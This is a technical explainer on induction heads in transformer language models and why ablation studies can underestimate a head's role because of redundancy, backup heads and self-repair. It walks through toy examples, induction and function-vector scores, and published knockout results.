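# Backup Induction Heads, Self-Repair and the Limits of Ablation Evidence

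## Induction heads, ablation and what a knockout is meant to show

An induction head is a small part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. When text repeats, the head copies whatever came next the last time. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head pushes the model towards "sat". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021) first described these heads in very small models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) then found them in every multi-layer model they examined, up to 13 billion parameters.

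Researchers usually test whether a particular head matters by ablation, also called knockout. They overwrite the head's output with something uninformative while the model runs, and see how the model's predictions change. However, other parts of the model often compensate for a missing head, so the predictions can stay nearly the same even when the head was contributing to them.

### The parts of a transformer

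A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each point in a text, it gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

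The model has a vector for each position in the text, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller models. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Researchers call taking input from the stream "reading" and adding output to it "writing".

A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads that work in parallel and an MLP layer. GPT-2 Small, the OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 heads across 12 layers. Only attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head spreads weights, adding up to 1, over that position and the earlier ones, and brings back a mixture of their information in those proportions. Separate sets of parameters determine where a head attends and what it carries back, so researchers can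 study or disturb one without the other. The MLP layer uses a set of neurons to process each position separately.

Before each layer reads the residual stream, and once more before the model computes its logits, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size. With that scale held fixed, the logit of a token is a plain sum with one term per component, as Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, set out:

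$$\text{logit} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i w \cdot c_i + \text{constant}$$

Here $c_i$ is the vector that component $i$ writes, $w$ is the direction in the residual stream that favors the token, and $\sigma$ is the scale. The sum lets us speak of a single head's contribution. But removing a head also changes $\sigma$, so every other term shifts slightly even if the other components write the same vectors.

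### Copying what came next

If the four tokens "kite plum drum kite" are part of a repeating sequence, the next token is "plum". Two heads in different layers can produce that prediction together.

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Induction head's attention from position 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | kite | none | low |
| 2 | plum | "kite came before" | high |
| 3 | drum | "plum came before" | low |
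| 4 | kite | "drum came before" | low |

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and records that token at the current position. Position 2 now holds the information that its own token is "plum" and that "kite" preceded it. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "kite", with the preceding tokens recorded at earlier positions. (The current position supplies a query, the earlier positions supply keys, and the head attends where query and key match.) The record at position 2 matches, so the head attends there, reads "plum", and writes a vector at position 4 that raises the logit of "plum".

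Elhage and colleagues explain that the keys come from tokens shifted one step back, so a search for "kite" lands on the token after it. This works whatever the tokens are. It requires two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "plum" and the second "kite" share no information until an earlier layer has moved some. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a model trained on a synthetic copying task developed this arrangement, with previous-token heads in its first layer and induction heads in its second, just as its error dropped.

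Real heads don't match the table exactly. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested the account on two-layer models in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Scherlis replaced each head's attention with an idealized rule and measured how much of the damage from ablating the head the rule avoided. For the previous-token head, always attending one token back avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token avoided about 65%, and adding matches two tokens long avoided another 10%. Longer matches also matter in a large model, Mistral-7B, where *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that a position following a two-token match draws more than twice the attention of one following a single-token match. GPT-2 also shows signs of another mechanism that produces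 the same result, in which an earlier head retrieves the *position* of the previous "kite" and the induction head attends to the position after it.

### The induction score

The mechanism is hard to trace in large models, so researchers identify induction heads there by their behavior. Olsson and colleagues classify a head as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Using random tokens rules out heads that merely favor plausible continuations, because random text has none.

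The induction score measures the attention half of this. Feed the model $N$ random tokens followed by the same $N$ again, and write $a_{i,j}$ for the weight a head places on position $j$ when the model is at position $i$. Then

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

Position $N+k$ in the second copy holds the same token as position $k$ in the first, so position $k+1$ comes just after the earlier occurrence. The sum has $N-1$ terms because the first copy's last token has no successor within that copy. For "kite plum drum kite plum drum", $N$ is 3 and the two terms are the attention from the second "kite" to the first "plum" and from the second "plum" to the first "drum". If these weights were 0.9 and 0.7, the score would be 0.8.

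*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the same average with $N$ = 1,000. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses it with $N$ = 50 and calls it the "prefix-matching score". Scores fall on a continuum, so the cut-off is a convention. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) take the top 2% of heads in each model.

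A high attention or copying score does not show that a head's main role is induction. One head in Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model scores 0.85 on attention and only 0.20 on copying (on a scale from −1 to 1), and on ordinary text it helps to translate between English, French and German. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay drawing on six months of research at Redwood, argues that many heads may do complicated work on natural text and fall back on induction when random tokens leave nothing else to use. Its best example comes from the IOI task (indirect object identification), in which GPT-2 Small must complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Four heads in the circuit for this task rank in the top 10% on both attention and copying, but only two of them act as induction heads. The other two are "name movers", which copy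 the answer to the output.

So a score picks out candidate heads. Ablation is the usual way to test whether the model causally relies on one of them for a given behavior.

### Removing a head

Ablation replaces a component's output while the model runs, so that it no longer carries information about the input. The replacement can be zeros, an average, or the component's output on some other text, and the choice affects the result. Olsson and colleagues used zeros and loosely compared the procedure to a gene knockout in biology, where the loss of a function suggests what the gene did.

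The change in the output depends on what the rest of the model may do in response. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrowed two terms from causal inference to keep this straight. Let $Y$ be the logit of the right token in an ordinary run, and let $z'$ be the replacement for the head's output $Z$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(Z \leftarrow z') - Y$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(Z \leftarrow z',\ \text{all other components frozen}) - Y$$

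A plain ablation measures the total effect, because everything after the head runs again on the altered residual stream. For the direct effect, every other component keeps its output from the ordinary run, so only the head's own write to the final sum changes.

The previous-token head's direct and total effects can differ greatly. It writes information at position 2, but the prediction is made at position 4, and only another attention head can carry information between the two. That information therefore has no direct effect on the logit of "plum". Its total effect may be large, because the induction head has nothing to match without it. Olsson and colleagues also used an intermediate version, "pattern-preserving" ablation, which removes a head's output but keeps all attention patterns unchanged. This would miss the previous-token head's main effect, which is to change where a later head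 attends.

Researchers usually infer from ablation that if removing a head makes the model worse at some behavior, the head mattered for that behavior. This is reasonable, provided the replacement value did not do the damage by itself. The converse, that a head whose removal changes little was doing little, is problematic. It rests on an expectation, which McGrath and colleagues spell out, that ablating a component should hurt performance at least as much as its direct effect suggests, since later components also lose an input they were using.

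### When either head is enough

Suppose a model has two induction heads, A and B, and each writes the same signal with strength 4. A later MLP layer reads the combined signal and raises the right token's logit by its total strength, up to a maximum of 4. The rest of the model gives the right token a logit of 1 and its closest rival a logit of 3.

With both heads in place, the signal is 8, the MLP layer adds its maximum of 4, and the right token wins 5 to 3. Removing either A or B alone reduces the signal to 4 but leaves the score at 5 to 3. A researcher who tests the heads one at a time therefore measures no effect either time, and might conclude that neither head matters. Removing both lowers the right token's score to 1, and the model gets the answer wrong.

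This problem is an old one in the philosophy of causation, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies it to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit at once, though either rock alone would have broken it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats this kind of case as an OR gate. Breaking one input leaves the output unchanged, but restoring one input in a run where both are broken brings the behavior back. In the example, restoring A in the run that lacks both heads raises the logit from 1 to 5. Ablating A alone misses this effect because ablation tests whether a part is necessary, and A is sufficient but not necessary.

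Mueller concedes that when a network contains several causes of one effect, they usually add up, so removing any one of them measurably reduces the effect. Mueller had no confirmed case of pure redundancy in a large language model. Whether a single ablation shows an effect can also depend on what the researcher measures. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that take both images and text, in cases where the picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads flipped the model's answer on many examples, and on 85.5% of those, ablating any single head did not flip it. Single ablations still lowered the answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so counting only flipped answers would have missed most of these heads.

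### Three explanations for a small effect

If removing head A has only a small effect, A may be idle, another head may already be doing the same job (redundancy), or a later component may change what it does once A is gone (self-repair). The invented model can represent all three cases if the strengths of A and B vary and the MLP layer stays as it was.

| | A writes | B writes | B writes after A's removal | Logit, intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
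| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is idle | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundancy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Self-repair | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Removing A leaves the logit at 5 in every row. Removing both A and B does not fully distinguish the rows either, because redundancy and self-repair give the same four logits. They differ in B's own output, so the researcher has to measure it in the intact run and again after removing A. Layer order can also rule out self-repair by B. Information flows only forward through the layers, so B cannot respond to A's removal at that position if it is in the same layer as A or an earlier one.

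In the self-repair row, B is a backup head. It looks useless in the intact model because it writes nothing and removing it has no effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects, and differ only after another component is removed.

Redundancy alone is common. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites several examples, including a finding that 70–90% of the heads in BERT, an early text-reading transformer, can be removed with minimal loss. In a translation model with 48 heads, ablating one head at a time caused substantial drops in performance for only 17 of them, and some heads with readable attention patterns proved dispensable. When researchers then pruned that model, they remeasured the remaining heads after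 each removal in case those heads had begun to compensate.

Self-repair can occur without a stand-in like B. Suppose A adds 4 to the right token's logit and a later component, responding to A's signal, subtracts 3. Removing A also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 1, although A's direct effect was 4. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call such a component a counterweight and argue that much of what looks like repair is opposition that existed before the ablation.

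## What happens when induction heads are removed

Olsson and colleagues ran the first large set of knockouts to test whether induction heads account for in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by drawing on earlier parts of a text. They measured this ability as the gap between the model's loss at the 50th token and its loss at the 500th, which Yin and Steinhardt later named the token-loss difference. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it usually falls as a text goes on. The gap was about 0.4 in trained models with two or more layers, so the 500th token typically got about 1.5 times the probability of the 50th. If removing a head shrinks the gap, the head was helping the model use context.

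Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from models with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer, keeping attention patterns fixed. They repeated this at many stages of training, for more than 50,000 ablations. In the models without MLP layers, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. For most of the other heads, removal increased measured in-context learning. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from the earlier text. Damaging the general knowledge leaves more for the earlier text to contribute, so the score can rise even though the model has become worse.

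"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" treats its ablations as strong evidence that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but only suggestive evidence for small models with MLP layers. It reports no ablations on its larger models. Larger models have more heads to test and each test takes more computation, so the paper estimates that testing every head in a model 1,000 times larger takes about 10,000 times as much computation. Its evidence for the larger models is mainly that induction heads form during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improves sharply.

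### Removing one head, or keeping only one

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found a clear example of induction heads that duplicate one another. They trained a two-layer attention-only model on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two characters, each followed by its label, and then a third character from one of the same two classes, which the model has to label. Labels change at random between sequences, so the model can find the answer only in the context. The model reached 99.99% accuracy. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behavior, and Head 3 showed the most.

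When Singh and colleagues removed Head 3, accuracy was still around 98%. Removing any other single head made almost no difference. They also tested second-layer heads one at a time with all the others switched off. Head 3 alone reached about 98%, as did the other seven together. Some of the weaker heads also did well alone, and heads with stronger induction behavior generally did better. The single-head removals on their own would have suggested that Head 3 does a little and the other seven do nothing.

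All eight heads are in the same layer, so this is redundancy rather than self-repair. Their contributions add up to more than the task needs.

The model could also learn the task with only one second-layer head active. Whichever head Singh and colleagues chose, the model still became nearly perfect, but training took somewhat longer. The first layer contained duplicates as well. Each of its three previous-token heads was enough on its own to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance.

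### Few-shot learning in larger models

The second and now more common meaning of "in-context learning" is few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several solved examples of a task followed by a new case. Researchers measure how often the model gets the new case right.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested whether this ability depends on induction heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by induction score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. That is about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads, and 23 or 69 of InternLM2's 2,304. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random heads from the same layers, in case damage to any heads in those layers would impair performance.

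Some of the tasks were abstract puzzles. In one, the model had to label a string of four letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, like "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters were random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after ten examples, where guessing would give 50%.

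| Task | Model | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter pairs | Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Letter pairs | InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs | Llama-3-8B | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs | InternLM2-20B | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

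In the word-pair task, a head can only help by matching words of the same category, not by literal copying, because "mango monkey" cannot appear as an example when the new case is "mango shark". Removing 10 induction heads from Llama-3-8B left this ability almost intact, but removing 31 did not.

Crosbie and Shutova also used ordinary language tasks, on which a model may do fairly well without examples, and measured how much ten examples improved accuracy. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this improvement by 63.8% on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task, removing the induction heads cut the improvement by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. On hate-speech detection, there was no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

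A further experiment on the puzzles left the heads in place and blocked only the attention links that induction heads need, which run from each token to the tokens that followed similar tokens earlier. In Llama-3-8B, blocking these links in the top 1% of heads lowered letter-pair accuracy to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% measured when the heads were removed. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the links in the top 3% of heads did more damage than removing those heads, with accuracy at 61.2% after blocking and 72.5% after removal. Perhaps a blocked head attends to other tokens and produces misleading output, whereas the average output that replaces a removed head is harmless.

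### Function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt argue that few-shot learning depends mostly on function vector (FV) heads rather than induction heads. Two research groups independently discovered function vectors in 2023. A function vector encodes a task, such as "give the opposite", and adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without useful examples. FV heads are the attention heads that write this information.

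To find them, researchers test whether a head's output can rescue a prompt with bad examples. Suppose the task is opposites, and a normal prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, big:". The researchers first record a head's average output, $\bar{a}$, over many normal prompts for the task. They then shuffle the answers, giving "hot: short, tall: cold, big:", so that the examples no longer demonstrate opposites. Finally, they run this shuffled prompt, $\tilde{p}$, with $\bar{a}$ in place of the head's output $a$, and see whether the correct answer $y$ ("small") becomes more probable:

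$$\text{FV score} = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a \leftarrow \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They removed the top 1% to 20% of heads by induction score or by FV score, replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples each. Removing FV heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads. So far this is compatible with what Crosbie and Shutova found.

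Heads with a high induction score also tend to have a high function vector (FV) score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both, but in most models the top FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the FV score. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score will therefore also remove some of the strongest FV heads.

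To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt spared any head in the top 2% by FV score when they removed induction heads, and any head in the top 2% by induction score when they removed FV heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still hurt it a lot. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types of head mattered about equally.

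The same ablations produced the opposite result for the token-loss difference. In the larger models, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing FV heads did, although the gap narrowed as model size increased. In the smallest models, neither ablation reduced it more than removing random heads did.

The two measures test different abilities. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so a model can predict some later tokens by copying earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues give the example of the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "The Dursleys" appears several times. As induction heads form during training, the model gets much better at predicting the last token of that phrase. In a few-shot task, the model has to work out a rule from the examples and apply it to a new case, and the right answer may not appear in the prompt.

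Many FV heads start out as induction heads. In the Pythia models, which have public snapshots from throughout training, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Some heads lose induction score while they gain FV score, and Yin and Steinhardt found none that went the other way. They conjecture that induction helps the model learn the more complex FV mechanism. These heads may instead still perform both functions, with their induction scores falling only because they spread their attention over more uses. Yin and Steinhardt find this harder to reconcile with the damage caused by removing FV heads that have low induction scores.

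### Do induction heads drive few-shot learning?

If Yin and Steinhardt are right, earlier studies attributed damage to the loss of induction heads when it came from removing FV heads on the same list. Crosbie and Shutova's control does not rule this out. Random heads from the same layers mostly score low on both measures, so comparing against them shows that the removed heads mattered more than random ones, but not which of their abilities mattered.

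The attention-blocking experiment is better evidence for induction because it disables one pattern of attention and leaves the rest of the head intact. But the blocked pattern includes attention to the labels in the examples, which a head that works out the task might also need.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In the "Foo" and "Bar" puzzles, every possible answer is in the prompt, so a head can solve the task by finding a similar example and copying its label. Yin and Steinhardt's tasks include capitalizing a word and naming the next item in a series, where the prompt often contains no answer to copy. Induction heads could well matter more when the answer is in the prompt, though neither study set out to test this.

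The comparison between induction heads and function vector (FV) heads is also somewhat uneven. An FV score measures a head's causal effect on few-shot answers, while an induction score measures only where a head attends on random tokens. Ranking by FV score therefore selects heads already known to affect few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt avoided direct overlap by scoring heads and testing ablations on different tasks, but the selection method still favors FV heads.

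The exclusion test shows that larger models can do without many of their induction heads as long as their best FV heads are intact. The spared heads might be compensating for the missing ones.

A replication in newly trained models supports the split between the two measures. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) applied the exclusion rule to three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. One was conventional, one started training with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of its own layers, and one ran the same eight-layer block twice on each pass. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more.

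However, once enough heads were gone, the grown and looped models depended on induction heads more than the conventional one did, on both measures. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends partly on how its developers built it. When Kapl and colleagues removed 9% of heads, the damage from removing FV heads mostly leveled off over the course of a text, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing further into the text, where there is more to copy.

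### Models that paraphrase instead of copying

Removing heads can change how a model carries out a task without making it fail. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words. Suppose a text contains "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model reaches "w" again, a token induction head attends to "ax", which followed the first "w", while a concept induction head attends to "wing", because models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token.

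Token induction heads and concept induction heads were identified by taking a head's output from a prompt with a repeated sequence and inserting it into a prompt without the repetition. Token induction heads are those that most raise the probability of the next token in a random sequence. Concept induction heads are those that most raise the probability of a word's second token before the model has produced the first, which suggests that they carry the whole word.

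They then replaced the top heads of each type with averages and gave the models lists of ten words to copy or transform. In Llama-2-7b, removing token induction heads ruined the copying of random tokens but left the copying of English words intact. Removing concept induction heads also left English copying intact, but it damaged translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms. Either type of head is enough to copy an English word, so a test of English copying alone would have shown no effect from removing either type. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved much like Llama-2-7b, but removing token induction heads from Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results.

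With longer passages, the models began to paraphrase. Feucht and colleagues removed the top 32 token induction heads from Llama-2-7b and prompted it to copy a literary sentence. The model preserved most of the meaning but dropped the phrase "not without pleasure", changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", and reordered the later phrases. Llama-3-8b, prompted to copy a Python loop, rewrote it as a list comprehension, a more compact way to build the same list. These are individual examples, and the number of heads removed matters because removing 32 disrupted verbatim copying but still left the models able to copy to some extent.

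### How many heads, which measure and which control

The number of heads can decide the result by itself. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, removed between one and ten induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B, using puzzles modeled on those of Crosbie and Shutova. Removing one head had a minimal effect. They report that with three or more gone, the share of patterned examples that the model recognized fell by about 75 to 77 percentage points on letter puzzles and by 53 to 63 on word puzzles. (Their results table lists nearly the same figures for removing the top 3% of heads, which would be 31 heads, so the exact number needed is uncertain.)

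Doan and colleagues also removed induction heads together with 250 MLP neurons in late layers that become more active when the model repeats itself. On three of the five puzzles, pattern recognition fell by more than 90 points, further than when they removed the heads or the neurons alone. They suggest that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons. If the heads and neurons worked only in this sequence, though, removing either should do as much damage as removing both. The extra damage suggests that they also contribute separately.

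*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* shows that the effect of removing induction heads can appear abruptly. Its first experiment gives a model 500 common words in random order, repeats a word from the middle of the list, and measures the probability of the word that came next the first time. In the base version of Gemma-2-9b, this probability was 0.071 with every head in place, 0.053 with the top 20 induction heads removed, and 0.002 with the top 30 removed. A researcher who had stopped at 20 would have concluded that these heads matter only slightly. Removing heads from only the upper or only the lower half of the layers did less damage than removing the same number from the whole model.

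The apparent size of an effect also depends on the measure used. In the letter-pair puzzle, with ten examples and the top 3% of heads removed, the accuracy of Doan and colleagues' model fell by 76.7 percentage points on patterned strings but rose by 14.5 points on random strings. Because the two classes were equally large, overall accuracy fell by only about 31 points. The improvement on random strings may not reflect greater ability, since a model that can no longer detect patterns will tend to answer "no pattern", which is correct for every random string.

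Random controls can also mislead. In the word-list experiment, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* drew its random heads from outside the top 300 by induction score. Removing 100 of them from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B raised the probability of the next word from 0.001 to 0.009. Some of these heads may work against copying in the intact model. If so, the effect of removing induction heads will look larger when compared with random ablation than when compared with the intact model.

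A second experiment in the same study measured recall in order. The prompt contains lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model must copy a new list. The measure is the probability that the model follows each letter with the one that came after it in the list. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, this was 0.98 with all heads present. It dropped to 0.28 after the removal of 50 induction heads, but only to 0.90 after the removal of 50 random ones. The base version gave a less tidy picture:

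| Heads removed | 0 | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest induction scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When 25 heads were removed, random selection did slightly more damage than targeted selection. Results varied widely between prompts, so a comparison at a single number of heads is weak evidence in either direction.

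Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether stronger induction heads are also more necessary. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some on natural text alone and others with added snippets in which 20 random tokens appear twice. They then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, which is one head per layer in models this small, and compared the effect with removing the same number of random heads. In the 1-billion-parameter model trained on natural text alone, removing the induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy by 19.5% of its original value, while removing random heads lowered it by 4.0%. In the 0.13-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of text, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy by 22.6%, while removing random heads raised it by 17%.

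The snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers at the two smaller sizes. Yet at those sizes, removing the top induction heads lowered performance by only 4.9% and 10.3% in the snippet-trained models, compared with 22.6% and 14.6% in the models trained on natural text alone. Sabry and Belz suggest that early training on copying had produced several heads that could back one another up. The smaller drops are consistent with that, but also with the snippet-trained models having relied less on induction to begin with.

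## Measuring how much the rest of the model compensates

Researchers have to compare what the other components write when the head is present and when it is removed to tell backup from lower reliance on induction, as in Sabry and Belz's snippet-trained models. McGrath and colleagues developed a way to do this for whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda adapted it to single heads.

### Comparing two runs

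The method relies on the breakdown of a token's logit into one contribution per component. It has four steps.

1. Run the model normally and record each component's direct effect on the logit of a chosen token, counting it as positive if the component helps the token.
2. Run the model again with one component's output replaced, and let everything after it respond.
3. Record all the direct effects again, using the normalization scale from the normal run.
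4. Subtract the old values from the new ones and add up the changes in the later components.

Suppose head A adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The direct effects might look like this:

| Component | Normal run | A removed | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier head | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Head A | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Later head B | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
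| Later MLP layer | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect ($DE$):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

In this example, the compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Head B contributes 0.2 of this by adding more, and the MLP layer contributes 0.1 by subtracting less.

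McGrath and colleagues add up the later changes directly:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{c\ \text{after}\ A}\left(DE_c^{\,\text{ablated}} - DE_c^{\,\text{normal}}\right)$$

In the table, this also gives 0.3. In a real model the two results can differ, because removing a head also changes the final normalization scale. Rushing and Nanda count the effect of that change as repair, while McGrath and colleagues leave it out of their sum. Both groups first subtract the average logit across the vocabulary, since only differences between logits matter.

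### The Hydra experiment

McGrath and colleagues applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on another prompt. When they ablated an attention layer, they removed all of its heads together. Results varied a lot with the choice of replacement prompt, so they averaged the effects of 15 replacements.

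For most layers and prompts, ablating the layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect on it. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then added far more to the answer's logit than before. They named this response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The other later attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit and now lowered it less.

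McGrath and colleagues then compared, across all the prompts, each attention layer's direct effect with the compensation that followed its removal. The relationship was strongest at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. The size of the compensation was therefore highly predictable at that layer, but the 92% doesn't measure how much of the loss was restored. Compensation that always restored a tenth of the loss could fit a line just as well.

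The slope of the line shows how much of the loss the model recovers. It was below one at every layer after layer 13, so compensation there was incomplete. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the loss. Removing one of these layers that had added 1 logit would therefore lower the final logit by about 0.3.

The source of the compensation also changed with depth. After ablations in early layers, much of it came from other attention layers. After ablations at layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers subtracting less. The 92% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether attention heads take over from one another.

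### Erasure and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that ablating a component can leave the output unchanged for two different reasons. An early component copies the input $u$, so $x = u$. A later component adds some function $f$ of both, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

They ask which functions would leave $y$ unchanged when a researcher sets $x$ to zero, and give two:

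$$f(x,u) = -x \qquad \text{(erasure)}$$

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{(self-repair)}$$

With $u = 4$, the values are:

| | $x$ | $f$ | $y$ | $x$ ablated | $f$ afterwards | $y$ afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In both rows, $x$ has a direct effect of 4, ablating it leaves the output unchanged, and $f$ rises by 4, so both formulas give 4 logits of compensation. But under erasure the early component's signal never reached the output, whereas under self-repair it supplied the whole output until a backup replaced it. The rows differ in the value of $f$ in the normal run, which is −4 under erasure and 0 under self-repair. A researcher who reports only the changes after an ablation leaves this value out.

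(McGrath and colleagues reserve the name "self-repair" for the second function. Rushing and Nanda's formula counts both, and so does the wider definition of self-repair as any later change that offsets part of the loss.)

Something like erasure is common in newer models even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers write, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, especially in the first two-thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' vectors was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. When they varied the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction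 varied roughly in proportion. Ablating such a layer should therefore also reduce the next layer's correction, although a correction measured across the whole vector need not affect the logit of any particular token.

### Single heads on ordinary text

The Chinchilla experiment covered one kind of prompt and removed whole layers, so the compensation might have been a response to unusually heavy damage. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on general text. They ran Pythia-1B on one million tokens from The Pile, the text collection it was trained on, and ablated each head in turn by replacing its output with its output on other text. They measured how much this changed the logit of the actual next token. For many heads, the average drop in this logit across all tokens was smaller than the head's direct effect.

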